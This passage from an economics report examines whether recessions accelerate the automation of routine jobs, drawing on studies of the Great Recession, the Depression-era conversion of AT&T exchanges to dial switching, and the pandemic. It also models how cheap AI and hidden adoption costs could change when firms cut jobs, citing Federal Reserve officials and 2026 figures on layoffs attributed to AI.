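Forsythe and colleagues also calculated what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs from three years earlier. That share jumped in the spring of 2020. By June 2022 it was back to normal for broad occupational groups but still somewhat high for narrower ones. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, by contrast, the mix of jobs stabilized without returning to what it had been.

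The 2020 recovery did not fit the theory that recessions eliminate routine jobs, because the jobs that were slow to return were non-routine. Low-paid service work, such as serving food, had held up well in earlier recessions. This time it suffered most, while manufacturing, which has many routine manual jobs, did relatively well, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Labor Market Recovery During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). Employers were still advertising plenty of service jobs in 2022, so Forsythe and colleagues attribute the shortfall in service employment mainly to workers who had found something better.

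Steijn found a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where low-income jobs fell by 12.3% a year during the pandemic while middle-income jobs stayed fairly stable. Occupations with more routine work grew slightly faster than others, partly because many clerical jobs in production and transport counted as essential. The best predictor of growth was whether people could do the job from home, a factor that had been irrelevant in the financial crisis.

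One group of routine workers, those in office and administrative support, may not have shared in Oregon's recovery from the pandemic. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis' *Job Polarization, a 2023 Post-Pandemic Update* (2024) reports that the state's middle-wage jobs took three or four years to recover, compared with seven after the 2001 recession and twelve after the Great Recession. By May 2023, construction, factory and transport jobs had grown well past their pre-pandemic level, but office and administrative support was down by 6%, or 14,150 jobs, with no sign of recovery.

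These figures cover only one state, and the federal agency that publishes them advises against comparing them over time. But a similar loss of clerks could easily be missed in the national figures, because Forsythe and colleagues group office support with sales, teaching and some healthcare work, and growth in a few of these could have offset it. The Oregon office suggests that remote working may have reduced the need for support staff. Software is an obvious alternative explanation, and the figures don't show which was responsible.

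The 2020 recession shows that a deep recession need not remove routine jobs for good, but it is unclear how much weight to give it. It began with a virus and government restrictions and was soon over, and employers expected their customers back. A firm that hopes to reopen by summer has little reason to redesign its back office. But output fell so steeply that, under the opportunity-cost theory, some firms should have used the downturn to install new systems. Perhaps they did, in ways that do not show up in broad job counts. A long slump in which employers dismiss people outright would be more like the earlier three recessions.

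Routine jobs can also decline with hardly any recession. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, report that retail sales employment fell by 25% in a decade, probably because online selling technology improved. The only recession in that decade was the brief one of 2020. They also find that the US labour market has stopped polarising, with employment declining in low-paid and middle-paid occupations and growing in highly paid ones. Jaimovich and Siu's staircase describes the years from 1990 to 2017, and job losses from technology that has spread since then may not be concentrated in recessions.

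### What a job count leaves out

None of these figures can show that a particular job was lost to technology. Jaimovich and Siu class travel agents as routine workers. Suppose an agency dismissed five of them in late 2001 because fewer people were flying. When travel recovered, many customers booked online, and the agency never refilled the posts. The survey would record five routine jobs lost in a recession, but not that falling sales caused the dismissals or that technology only later removed the reason to rehire.

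An employer might also have moved the work abroad. A data-entry job that goes to a contractor in Manila reduces American employment just as one that goes to a computer does, and a recession gives firms a similar reason to make either change. Other routine jobs disappear when a company fails and its competitors, who may use no better technology, take over its customers. Economists have good evidence that technology drives the long decline in routine work, but employment figures alone give them much less evidence about why so much of the decline fell in particular months.

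Job counts can miss automation as well as exaggerate it. If an insurer keeps all its claims clerks but lets software do half their checks, the survey shows no change, because it records people's occupations and not how much of the checking they still do.

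## Whether firms installed new technology during recessions

To find out whether machines took over the jobs lost in recessions, researchers need records of what firms bought, or at least of how they changed the remaining jobs. The most detailed records come from the Great Recession. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers in the American cities it hit hardest began asking for more skills in job adverts, were still asking for them years later, and invested more in equipment. Other economists think employers asked for more skills mainly because they had more applicants to choose from. New technology and the surplus of applicants probably both played a part.

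### What employers asked for

Burning Glass Technologies, a labour-market data company, gathers job adverts from about 40,000 job boards and company websites, removes duplicates and sorts the text into standard categories. Hershbein and Kahn used nearly 100 million of these adverts, from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They recorded whether each advert asked for experience, computer skills, cognitive skills or a minimum level of education. An advert counted as asking for cognitive skills if its list of skills contained fragments such as "analy", "decision" or "thinking".

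Job adverts can show changes that employment surveys miss. Hershbein and Kahn give the example of a salesperson who once spent most of the day on client relations and now has to use data analysis to decide what to offer each client. The job title stays the same, but the employer may list different skills in the next advert.

The share of job adverts that specified some level of education rose from 34% in 2007 to 57% in 2010 to 2015. The recession may have caused some of this rise, but posting adverts online was also becoming cheaper and more common, and employers may have been raising their standards anyway. Hershbein and Kahn therefore examined whether requirements rose more in the cities where the recession was worse.

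They estimated how badly the recession hit each of 381 metropolitan areas from the industries it had beforehand:

projected growth = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × industry's national job growth)

shock = projected growth in 2006 − projected growth in 2009

Suppose car making provides 30% of the jobs in one city and 5% in another, and healthcare provides the rest. In 2006 both industries grow by 2% nationally. In 2009 car making shrinks by 20% while healthcare still grows by 2%. Job growth projected from these national rates falls from 2% to −4.6% in the first city, a shock of 6.6 points, and from 2% to 0.9% in the second, a shock of 1.1 points. Actual job losses would be a less reliable measure, because they also reflect local events such as people moving away.

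Hershbein and Kahn report their results as the difference between a hard-hit city, where the shock was worse than in about 90% of cities, and a lightly hit one, where it was worse than in only about 10%. Detroit is roughly an example of the first and Pittsburgh of the second. From 2007 to 2009, the unemployment rate rose by 2 percentage points more in a hard-hit city than in a lightly hit one.

| Requirement | Share of adverts in 2007 | Extra rise by 2010 in a hard-hit city | What remained in 2015 |
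|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 34% | 5.4 points | 76% of the extra rise |
| Experience | 32% | 5.0 points | 85% of the extra rise |
| Cognitive skills | 22% of adverts that listed any skills | 2.0 points | All of it, perhaps more |
| Computer skills | 28% of adverts that listed any skills | About 2 points | Still above the 2007 gap |

By 2015, unemployment in hard-hit cities had fallen back to a level similar to that in other places, but most of the extra requirements remained. Requirements rose just as much within occupations, so the increase did not come from a change in the mix of jobs on offer.

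Nearly half of the rise in job-ad requirements came from individual firms raising their own requirements. Much of the rest came from some firms stopping advertising after 2007 while others, with higher requirements, started. Some of the firms that stopped may have closed, and some that started may have been new, which would fit Schumpeter's idea that recessions clear out old methods. But a firm can also stop advertising because it has frozen hiring.

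These results have two limits. The adverts start in 2007, so nobody can check whether requirements were already rising faster in the cities that the recession later hit hard. Hershbein and Kahn found that employment and computer purchases had followed similar paths in hard-hit and less affected cities since 2000, but this is only indirect evidence that requirements had too. Comparing cities also misses anything that affected them all equally. If the banking crisis stopped firms everywhere from borrowing to automate, the recession could have slowed automation across the country even while hard-hit cities automated faster than the rest.

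### What employers bought

Hershbein and Kahn took their data on computers from Harte-Hanks, a market intelligence company that surveys businesses about their technology. From 2006 to 2012, workplaces in a hard-hit city added 1.5 more personal computers per worker than workplaces in a lightly hit one. They divided by the number of workers before the recession, so layoffs could not inflate the figure.

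The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The average workplace started with 0.75 computers per worker and added 0.93, so an extra 1.5 per worker cannot be typical of offices in hard-hit cities. Hershbein and Kahn attribute part of the large figure to extreme values. When they removed the top and bottom 1% of observations, the estimates shrank but the pattern remained.

By 2014 the gap had narrowed to about one computer per worker and was no longer statistically significant. Lightly hit cities may have been starting to catch up. If so, the recession led firms to buy computers earlier without changing how many they eventually bought, much as in the model of Kopytov and colleagues.

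Hershbein and Kahn also matched the adverts to the investment records of the firms that placed them. In hard-hit cities, skill requirements rose by roughly 30–50% more at firms that had invested heavily in computers than at firms that had invested little. They found a similar result for listed companies when they measured all property, plant and equipment rather than just computers. This links new equipment to new requirements within the same firms but doesn't establish which came first. A firm might have bought machines and then needed people who could run them, or hired more graduates and then bought them computers.

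The presence of computers at a firm is also weak evidence that software took over anyone's work. Kahn went further in a later summary, *Changes in the Character of the Labor Market over the Business Cycle* (Kahn, 2019), and described the technology that firms adopted as having replaced routine labour. The data can't confirm this, because the Harte-Hanks survey covered specific types of software consistently only from 2010, after the recession had ended. Hershbein and Kahn therefore could not track the purchases that most resemble AI.

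### Clerks and factory workers

The recession affected the two kinds of routine work very differently. In 2009, the risk of being laid off was higher in hard-hit cities than in lightly hit ones, by 0.8 percentage points for other workers and by nearly three times that for routine manual workers, such as machine operators. Routine manual workers' share of local employment also fell by about 2 points more in hard-hit cities, and only half of that gap had closed by 2015. Employers did not raise skill requirements for these jobs in any lasting way.

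Office, administrative and sales workers in hard-hit cities faced only a slightly higher risk of layoff, and their share of employment did not fall relative to other cities. But skill requirements rose more for them than for other workers, and by 2015 their median pay had grown by about 0.5% more. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the surviving office jobs had become less routine.

This result and the finding that routine office jobs disappeared in steps around recessions can both be true, because Jaimovich and Siu counted jobs across the whole country, whereas Hershbein and Kahn compared cities. If insurers and banks cut clerks at the same rate in Detroit and Pittsburgh, the national count would fall, but a comparison of the two cities would show no difference. Large employers might well do this, since a company that installs a new claims system usually installs it in all its offices.

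The office results suggest that a recession may leave a benefits agency or an insurer with fewer clerks doing harder jobs, rather than no clerks at all. Whether errors then go unnoticed depends on what the remaining clerks have time to do. Hershbein and Kahn use factory inspection as an illustration, though their results do not follow inspectors separately. Machine vision, which lets a computer recognise objects in camera images, could free an inspector from measuring parts and leave more time to investigate faults, or it could make the inspector redundant.

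### The crowd of applicants

Employers can also raise their requirements because more people are looking for work. When hundreds of people apply for a clerk's job, a manager can insist on a degree without paying more or buying a machine. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) uses online job adverts to show that education and experience requirements rose more in the states and occupations where the supply of available workers grew most. The pattern held even among adverts from the same firm for the same job title.

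A recession brings more applicants and lower sales at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the requirements in job adverts. Modestino and colleagues separated the two by studying soldiers who came home as the US withdrew troops from Iraq and Afghanistan. Returning soldiers increase the number of people looking for particular kinds of work in particular places, but they do not reduce local firms' sales or give managers idle time to reorganise. Employers also raised their requirements in response to the returning soldiers, which would not be expected if new technology were the explanation.

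In a 2015 version of the study, Modestino and colleagues estimated that the larger number of job seekers explained about 30% of the total rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010. According to an earlier draft of *Upskilling*, the rise in national unemployment over those years increased the share of adverts asking for a bachelor's degree by 2.2 percentage points within occupations. These effects are substantial, but they leave most of the rise unexplained. Technology may account for some of the remainder, but so could cheaper and longer online adverts.

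Researchers disagree most sharply about what happened once workers became scarce again. If employers had only been taking advantage of the slump, they should have dropped the extra requirements as applicants thinned out. In related work, Modestino and colleagues found that they did. Hershbein and Kahn reply that this conclusion relies heavily on a dip in 2012. In their figures, the extra education requirement within occupations fell from 5.3 points in 2010 to 2.4 in 2012, but rose to 4.0 the next year and 4.9 by 2015. A researcher whose data stopped in 2012 would reasonably have concluded that the effect was fading.

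| Finding | Plentiful applicants | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements jumped by 2010 | Explains it | Explains it |
| Requirements rose when soldiers came home | Explains it | Does not |
| Requirements for routine manual jobs rose briefly, then fell back | Explains it | Does not |
| Firms that raised requirements early mostly kept them to 2015 | Explains it poorly | Explains it |
| Requirements rose more at firms that invested more | Does not | Explains it |
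| Pay rose in the office jobs whose requirements rose most | Does not | Explains it |

Employers may have kept asking for degrees after the recession for reasons other than new technology. A personnel department that added a degree to its standard advert in 2010 may simply never have taken it out. The labour market may also have recovered less than the unemployment rate suggests. In 2015, the share of people without any college education who had a job was still about one percentage point lower in hard-hit cities. The link to investment is stronger evidence of new technology, because a habit of asking for degrees gives a firm no reason to buy machinery.

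The two explanations have opposite implications for oversight. If new technology drives the rise, a recession speeds up the redesign of office work. If plentiful applicants drive it, an agency still hiring in a recession can recruit better-qualified reviewers than it could in a boom, for the same salary.

### Firms with many routine workers

*Labor-Technology Substitution* (Zhang, 2019) comes closer to observing replacement, because it covers both investment in machines and cuts to routine staff at American firms. It uses occupational records from individual workplaces to calculate what share of each firm's labour was routine. In downturns, firms with a high share invested more in machines than others in the same industry, and also cut more of their routine workers.

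Zhang treats a routine workforce as a financial option, because a firm with many routine workers can choose when to replace them with machines. In the model, it does so when its productivity is low. Having this option limits the fall in the firm's value in a slump, so its shares are less risky than those of a firm that has already automated, and investors accept a lower expected return on them.

Zhang distinguishes options to grow, which raise a firm's output, from options to switch technology, which make it more efficient, in *Essay on labor-technology substitution and asset pricing*, the dissertation on which the study is based. The distinction helps explain how investment can fall in recessions while some firms automate. An insurer with falling sales doesn't need a new branch office, but a system that processes the same claims with fewer clerks may be worth as much as before. Total spending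 on equipment would then fall even if spending on technology to replace staff held steady or rose.

Comparing firms within an industry rules out the explanation that industries with many routine workers suffer more in recessions, but other explanations remain. For example, firms with many routine workers may have older equipment, and so have more to replace when they invest. The results are also relative, so every firm in an industry could have cut its investment in a recession, with those with many routine workers cutting least.

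### Telephone exchanges in the Great Depression

AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, slowed its automation during the Great Depression. The company had relied on operators, nearly all of them young women, to connect calls by plugging wires into switchboards. In 1919 it began converting exchanges to mechanical switching, which let callers dial numbers themselves. According to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), 32% of its telephones used the dial system by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

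Conversion therefore continued through the 1930s, but more slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, collected conversion dates from company records and thousands of newspaper pages, and report that AT&T planned few new conversions during the Depression. In their sample of nearly 3,000 cities, the number converting for the first time rose and then fell:

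| Period | Cities with a first conversion |
|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 |

The drop after 1930 could understate or overstate the Depression's effect. Each conversion took two to three years to prepare, so AT&T must have decided on some of the early 1930s conversions before the slump began, and the table may understate how sharply planning fell. But the company converted its largest cities first, and the smaller ones that remained had less to gain, so conversions would probably have slowed somewhat anyway.

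AT&T automated because operators in large cities could not keep up as the network grew, so a slump would not have encouraged it to buy machines. A network with N subscribers has N × (N − 1) / 2 possible connections, so growing from 1,000 subscribers to 10,000 raises the number of possible connections from about 500,000 to about 50 million. Growth stopped in the Depression, and the number of telephones in the US fell from 18.5 million in 1927 to 17.4 million in 1932.

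Under the opportunity-cost theory, AT&T had little reason to wait for a recession anyway, because it lost hardly any business by converting in a good year. Preparation took years, but engineers needed only a few minutes to cut the wires to the old switchboard and connect the new equipment. Lack of credit does not seem to have been the main obstacle either, since AT&T had good access to capital and made its own equipment. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a firm at risk of failing might have behaved differently.

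AT&T's experience may apply more closely to government agencies than to private firms. The company automated because demand was outgrowing its staff. Feigenbaum and Gross describe a similar case at the Internal Revenue Service, which replaced manual processing of tax returns with computers in the 1960s because returns were multiplying and the tax code was becoming more complex. AT&T automated more slowly in a slump, but a benefits agency could automate faster because a recession brings it more work.

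Preparation took so long because operators, besides connecting calls, timed them for billing, helped callers who could not get through and handled emergencies. AT&T had to find another way to do each of these things before it could remove the operators. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial and put letters on the dial so people could enter the name of an exchange. After conversion, it employed more mechanics and clerks, and also more managers and service inspectors, though from a low starting point.

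So automation does not always reduce the number of staff who check quality, at least when a company has years to plan. An organisation that needs to cut its budget within months may not discover everything its operators did until they have gone. Two to three years is longer than most recessions, including the Great Recession, which lasted 18 months. A project of that length could start in a recession, but most of its job losses would come later.

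The Depression made the job losses harder on workers. After a city converted to mechanical switching, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50–80%. Feigenbaum and Gross show that growth in secretarial and restaurant work usually made up for this loss for women who entered the labour market later, but less so where the Depression had left demand weak. Ten years after a city converted, the women who had already been operators there were less likely to have a job than operators in cities that had not converted, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation.

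### Infection, labour shortages and the 2020 recession

The 2020 recession is a poor test of the theory because employers had other reasons to automate at the time. Early in the pandemic, machines could keep a business open when its staff might infect each other or the customers. Later, machines could do jobs that employers were unable to fill. A restaurant that installed ordering screens in 2021 might have been worried about infection, short of waiters, or using a quiet period to reorganise.

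The timing and circumstances of automation could help separate these motives. Fear of infection should have led to automation wherever people worked close together, even if sales held up. Labour shortages should have had the most effect once customers had returned and wages were rising, when, under the opportunity-cost theory, firms should put off disruptive changes. The clearest sign of a recession effect would be automation at firms that had lost sales, had no trouble hiring and faced little risk of infection.

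The recession was also too short for most firms to choose and install a large system. Higher sales of robots or software in 2021 would therefore be weak evidence of how employers behave in an ordinary slump. Labour scarcity, which can also occur at the height of a boom, would explain the increase at least as well.

The telephone study is the only main study below that follows a specific machine replacing a specific group of workers. It is also the only one in which a slump slowed the adoption of new technology.

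| Study | Shock | Measure of technology | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershbein and Kahn | Great Recession, compared across cities | Computers per worker, firms' equipment and property, skills in job adverts | Hard-hit cities added more computers and raised skill requirements, mostly until at least 2015 | Misses effects common to all cities, and has no measure of software during the recession |
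| Modestino and colleagues | Great Recession and troop withdrawals | None directly, only skills in job adverts | Employers asked for more where applicants were plentiful | Leaves most of the rise in requirements unexplained |
| Zhang | Economic downturns, compared across firms in an industry | Investment in machines | Firms with more routine workers bought more machines and cut more routine staff | Such firms may differ in other ways, such as the age of their equipment |
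| Feigenbaum and Gross | Great Depression | Dates when cities converted to dial telephones | Conversions slowed | Covers one regulated monopoly that lost little business by converting |

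## How AI could change the timing of job cuts in the next recession

An employer that can adopt AI cheaply has little reason to wait for a recession. Under the adoption rule (S > K + d × p), the firm in the earlier example waited for a slump because its system saved $5m, while switching cost $6m in a good year and $4m in a slump. Suppose an AI system also saves an insurer $5m, but costs $0.3m to install and loses the firm a tenth of a year's output. If annual profit is again $6m in a good year and $2m in a slump, switching costs 0.3 + 0.1 × 6 = $0.9m in a good year and $0.5m in a slump. The saving far exceeds the cost in both cases, so the insurer can adopt at once.

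A recession changes the decision only at firms whose savings lie between the two costs, which are $4m and $6m for the older system and $0.5m and $0.9m for AI. If savings were spread evenly from zero to $10m across firms, a recession would lead 20% of them to install the older system but only 4% to install AI.

Cheap AI also makes it easier to automate when firms can't borrow much. An insurer whose bank will lend it only $2m in a slump cannot buy the older system, but it can probably find $0.3m for AI. AI therefore weakens both the opportunity-cost reason for automating in a recession and one of the main reasons for not automating, which is the difficulty of borrowing.

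Two other reasons for job cuts to cluster in recessions don't depend on installation costs. Managers may postpone layoffs until a recession gives them an excuse, and falling revenue pushes them to reduce a wage bill that doesn't shrink with sales. If AI is as cheap as in the example, these are the more likely causes of any wave of cuts in the next recession.

### What the price of the software leaves out

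If AI were that cheap to adopt, most firms that could gain from it would already use it widely. In a December 2025 Census Bureau survey, 17% of US businesses and about 30% of those with more than 250 employees said they used AI, according to *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a February 2026 speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. In a survey of mostly large firms by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% used AI in at least one business function, but most were still experimenting or running pilots. Adoption has grown since, but many firms either have little to save or face costs well above the price of the software.

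Some of these costs come from reorganising the work. Barr compares AI with electricity, which raised factory productivity only after owners had spent decades redesigning their factories around it. He also cites research on American manufacturers whose productivity fell after they adopted AI and only later rose above its old level. This temporary fall in productivity is part of d in the adoption rule.

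Correcting mistakes costs money every year, not only during the switch. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, include this cost in a model of when firms automate. A firm gives a task to AI when

cost of computing + wage × hours of human review and correction < wage × hours for a person to do the task

Suppose an employee who costs an insurer $40 an hour takes an hour to process a claims file. If a person needs 15 minutes to check and correct the AI's version, the review costs $10, and the insurer saves money as long as the computing costs less than $30. If the review takes 50 minutes, the computing has to cost less than about $7. Esposito and Zhang assume that firms do equally good work whether or not they use AI. A real insurer could also save money by checking less and accepting more errors.

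Hidden costs can bring back the incentive to wait, as another version of the example shows.

| | Cheap AI | AI with hidden costs |
|---|---|---|
| Savings (S) | $5m | $4m, after paying people to correct errors |
| Installation cost (K) | $0.3m | $1.5m, including links to other systems |
| Output lost in the switch (d) | 0.1 years | 0.5 years, including redesign and retraining |
| Total cost in a good year (p = $6m) | $0.9m | $4.5m |
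| Total cost in a slump (p = $2m) | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| Decision | Adopt at any time | Wait for a slump |

Which column is closer to reality depends on the task. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) describes a large company that built an AI system to answer employees' questions from its staff handbook and benefits records. Such a system needs little redesign, and if it fails, employees can ask the personnel department instead. A system that settles insurance claims has to work with policy records, payments and appeals, and its mistakes cost money.

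The hidden costs may also be falling, because AI can do part of the installation. Barr reports that AI tools halved the time the Federal Reserve took to update hundreds of its databases. The opportunity cost could therefore matter a great deal in a recession that began in 2027 but much less in one that began in 2032.

### Installing in good years and cutting in bad ones

When AT&T converted a telephone exchange, operators lost their jobs at about the same time, because they had no switchboard left to work at. A firm that installs AI, however, can keep its staff for years. Barr cites a study by Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who found that AI replaces labour in particular tasks but has little effect on total employment, because workers move to other tasks and firms expand elsewhere. He also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which far more of the firms using AI planned to retrain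 their staff than reported cutting jobs or scaling back hiring because of it.

The firm may be able to manage without some of those workers. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work in a claims office of 100 people during an expansion. The manager keeps everyone and uses the spare time to answer customers faster. Then a recession reduces the workload by 10%. The office would need 90 people without AI but needs only 72 with it, so the manager can dismiss 28 people instead of 10 and still process all the claims.

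The recession determined when people at this office lost their jobs, but it did not speed up automation, since the AI was already there. The cuts could also come quickly because the manager had had years to learn what the system could do.

How common this is depends on how many surplus workers firms are keeping, which is hard to observe. An employer can also shrink a department gradually by not replacing people who leave, as insurers have done with entry-level adjusters. If most employers do that, they will have few surplus staff left to cut in a recession.

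### What banks and central bankers expect

In an analysis based on 2025 figures, Murat Tasci, a senior US economist at the bank J.P. Morgan, argues that the next recession might cause "large-scale displacement" in non-routine cognitive occupations, such as engineering, design and law, which earlier recessions largely spared. He reasons that routine jobs took longer to return after each recession as automation spread, and that AI now exposes non-routine cognitive jobs to a similar risk. As AI becomes cheaper to adopt, these well-paid occupations could come under pressure, and another jobless recovery could follow.

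Routine occupations accounted for about nine in ten of the jobs lost in the three recessions before 2020, so heavy losses among professionals would be new. Those affected could include auditors and claims adjusters. The lack of precedent is only a weak argument against Tasci's view, because earlier software could not do most of these professionals' work.

His other evidence is open to question. He notes that people who last worked in non-routine cognitive jobs used to be the smallest group among the unemployed but now outnumber those from non-routine manual jobs. That could be because more Americans now work in non-routine cognitive jobs, even if each of them is no more likely to lose one. His point about falling costs can also count against the forecast, since the cheaper AI becomes, the less reason a firm has to wait for a recession. The forecast makes more sense if employers adopt AI before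 a recession and delay the layoffs until it comes.

Goldman Sachs economists David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei made a more cautious prediction. In a note quoted in Wilkins's *Goldman Sachs Says Gen Z Is Pretty Much Permanently Screwed*, they wrote that the full consequences of AI for workers "might not become apparent until a recession hits". They expect output to keep growing with only modest job growth, mostly because AI raises productivity.

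A recession could cause job losses from AI, or it could only reveal how far AI has already reduced the need for workers. During an expansion, a firm that uses AI to produce 4% more with the same staff doesn't lay anyone off, and nobody sees the people it would otherwise have hired. If the firm cuts jobs when sales fall, it can leave them unfilled when sales recover. The effect of AI would then be clearest in the recovery, as the loss of routine jobs was after 1990.

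In February 2026, Federal Reserve governor Barr described three scenarios for AI. In the first, firms adopt it gradually. In the second, it spreads so fast that unemployment soars while output booms. In the third, progress stalls or investment collapses. He judged that the research so far best fitted gradual adoption, but warned that a labour market with so little hiring and firing "could be especially vulnerable to negative shocks". People laid off in such a market would find few vacancies.

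Barr linked recent investment in labour-saving technology to the tight labour market after the pandemic, when employers had trouble finding staff. If shortages drive automation, a recession should slow it by giving employers more applicants. Barr did not predict that a recession would speed up the replacement of workers. By November he still saw "relatively little displacement", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), but he thought AI might already be substituting for younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. He said dislocations could be large if the labour market changed quickly.

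Lisa Cook, another governor, has argued that the Federal Reserve may have trouble reducing unemployment caused by AI. Central banks usually respond to a recession by lowering interest rates, so that people and firms spend more and employers hire again. In a speech covered in Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026), Cook said that if people are out of work because AI does their jobs, extra spending may mostly raise prices. Barr adds that officials would find it hard to tell at the time whether AI or the recession was causing unemployment. If they held back from cutting rates for fear of inflation, the slump could last longer, and more firms would have time to reorganise.

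In May, Cook (2026) said in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that job losses from AI could come before job gains, though she saw no conclusive evidence of this yet. She said businesses were adopting AI faster, but many had not used it to change how they organise work. In a Federal Reserve survey, the vast majority of small businesses reported that AI had not changed their labour costs. If Cook is right, much of the disruptive reorganisation is still to come, and reorganising costs businesses less when sales are low.

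### If the AI boom ends in a recession

The next recession could begin in the AI industry. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh described how this might happen in a speech on 16 November 2026 (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). After heavy investment and large gains in share prices, the expected returns could fail to appear. Share prices would then fall, the economy would slow and unemployment would rise. Warsh presented this as an illustration, not a forecast (Inquisitr, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*).

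Greg Rosalsky's NPR article *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) suggests that a recession caused by a burst AI bubble could speed up the replacement of workers with AI, so that people lose their savings first and their jobs afterwards. It draws on the economist Charles Kindleberger, whose history of financial crises showed that investors can overpay for a technology that really does transform the economy. This happened with American railways, and the collapse of the railway boom set off the Panic of 1873.

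A crash in AI shares would affect many people. Rosalsky cites a J.P. Morgan analysis in which 42 AI-related companies accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 share index since early 2024. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that a reversal of AI spending could push some economies into recession, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*.

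The damage would depend heavily on debt. The dot-com crash led to a fairly mild recession, partly because companies had borrowed less to finance that boom. AI companies are now borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars. Cook said debt was unlikely to return to its levels before the 2008 financial crisis, even under very ambitious projections.

Whether workers would then lose their jobs to AI depends partly on why investors lost money. Investors could lose money even if AI works well, because many companies may sell similar models and competition would drive down prices and profits. Employers could then buy capable AI at a low price during a recession. Rosalsky's sequence requires this case. Investors could also lose money because AI turns out to be unable to do difficult work. Barr is referring to this second case when he says that disappointing AI would shift the main risk from the labour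 market to the financial sector.

Falling prices would matter most for tasks that need a lot of computing and little checking. The claims file discussed earlier costs $40 to process by hand and needs 15 minutes of review if AI does the work. If the computing costs $35, AI costs $45 in total and the insurer keeps the work with its staff. If a price war halves the computing cost, the total falls to $27.50 and AI becomes the cheaper choice. But if the file needed 50 minutes of review and $10 of computing, halving the computing cost would save only $5, and the insurer would gain more by shortening the review.

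Data centres would also outlast the companies that built them. A new owner who bought one cheaply from a bankrupt developer could charge less and still make a profit.

Other consequences of a crash would slow replacement. A start-up that had sold an insurer its claims system could fail, and the insurer would have to pay to switch again. If it had already dismissed its clerks, it might have nobody to process claims in the meantime. Other firms would see this and become more cautious about depending on a small supplier.

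AI prices could also rise. If AI companies now charge less than their services cost and investors cover the loss, the surviving companies would have to charge more once those investors left. Prices might therefore fall at first, while companies competed for customers, and rise after several of them closed. A firm that planned its job cuts around the low price would then save less than it expected.

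Finally, as Rosalsky points out, a downturn could leave businesses with less money to invest in AI. This would hardly matter if switching to AI cost $0.3m, but it would matter a good deal if integration and redesign made up most of the cost. A financial crisis would make the problem worse because banks would be less willing to lend.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

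| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 112,713 (about 16,100 a month) | 477,033 | 24% |
| August–September | 7,423 (about 3,700 a month) | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| Total to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The August–September figures are the total minus the other periods. Announced job cuts attributed to AI were 160% higher than in the first eleven months of 2025, while total announced cuts were 41% lower. Much of the overall fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92% to 23,794 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Excluding government, cuts fell by roughly a quarter. The rise in AI-attributed layoffs therefore came in a year with few layoffs overall, not in a slump.

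Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly figure on record. The second-highest was 5,459, in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate, a large insurer, named AI as a factor in its cuts. The new record was set outside a recession, so insurers don't need one to make deep cuts, though they might still cut more in one.

The reasons employers give for job cuts are weak evidence of the actual causes. Challenger records these reasons without checking them, and a company may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising than that it expects lower sales. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that reports of AI replacing workers en masse do not match the labour data. Employers can also understate the role of AI by calling a cut "restructuring" when software made it possible.

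The count also swings sharply from month to month, and its sixteenfold rise between October and November was too large to reflect improvements in AI alone. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and some cover years of future cuts. In November, for instance, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Some announced cuts never happen, and the count leaves out jobs that employers stop filling.

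In a recession, the number of layoffs attributed to AI might fall even as AI replaced more workers. Almost any employer could truthfully cite economic conditions as the reason for layoffs, including one that was replacing staff with AI. Economic conditions were already the most common reason employers gave in November, with 25,107 cuts.

### What the employment data show so far

Payroll records are better evidence than announcements, and so far they show limited effects. Barr cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that used data from the payroll company ADP. It found that in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of early-career workers fell relative to that of experienced colleagues and of young workers in less exposed fields. J.P. Morgan's economists found little connection between AI use and job growth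 in 2025, except in some technology industries that had stopped growing at the end of 2022. Those industries had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so AI may not be the only reason they stopped growing.

Esposito and Zhang, researchers at the company micro1, extend the record to the first quarter of 2026. They compared industries by how much language models could affect their work. More exposed industries did not differ from others in job changes at established workplaces or in the number of jobs created by new ones. They note that their model predicts this result when adoption is gradual, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

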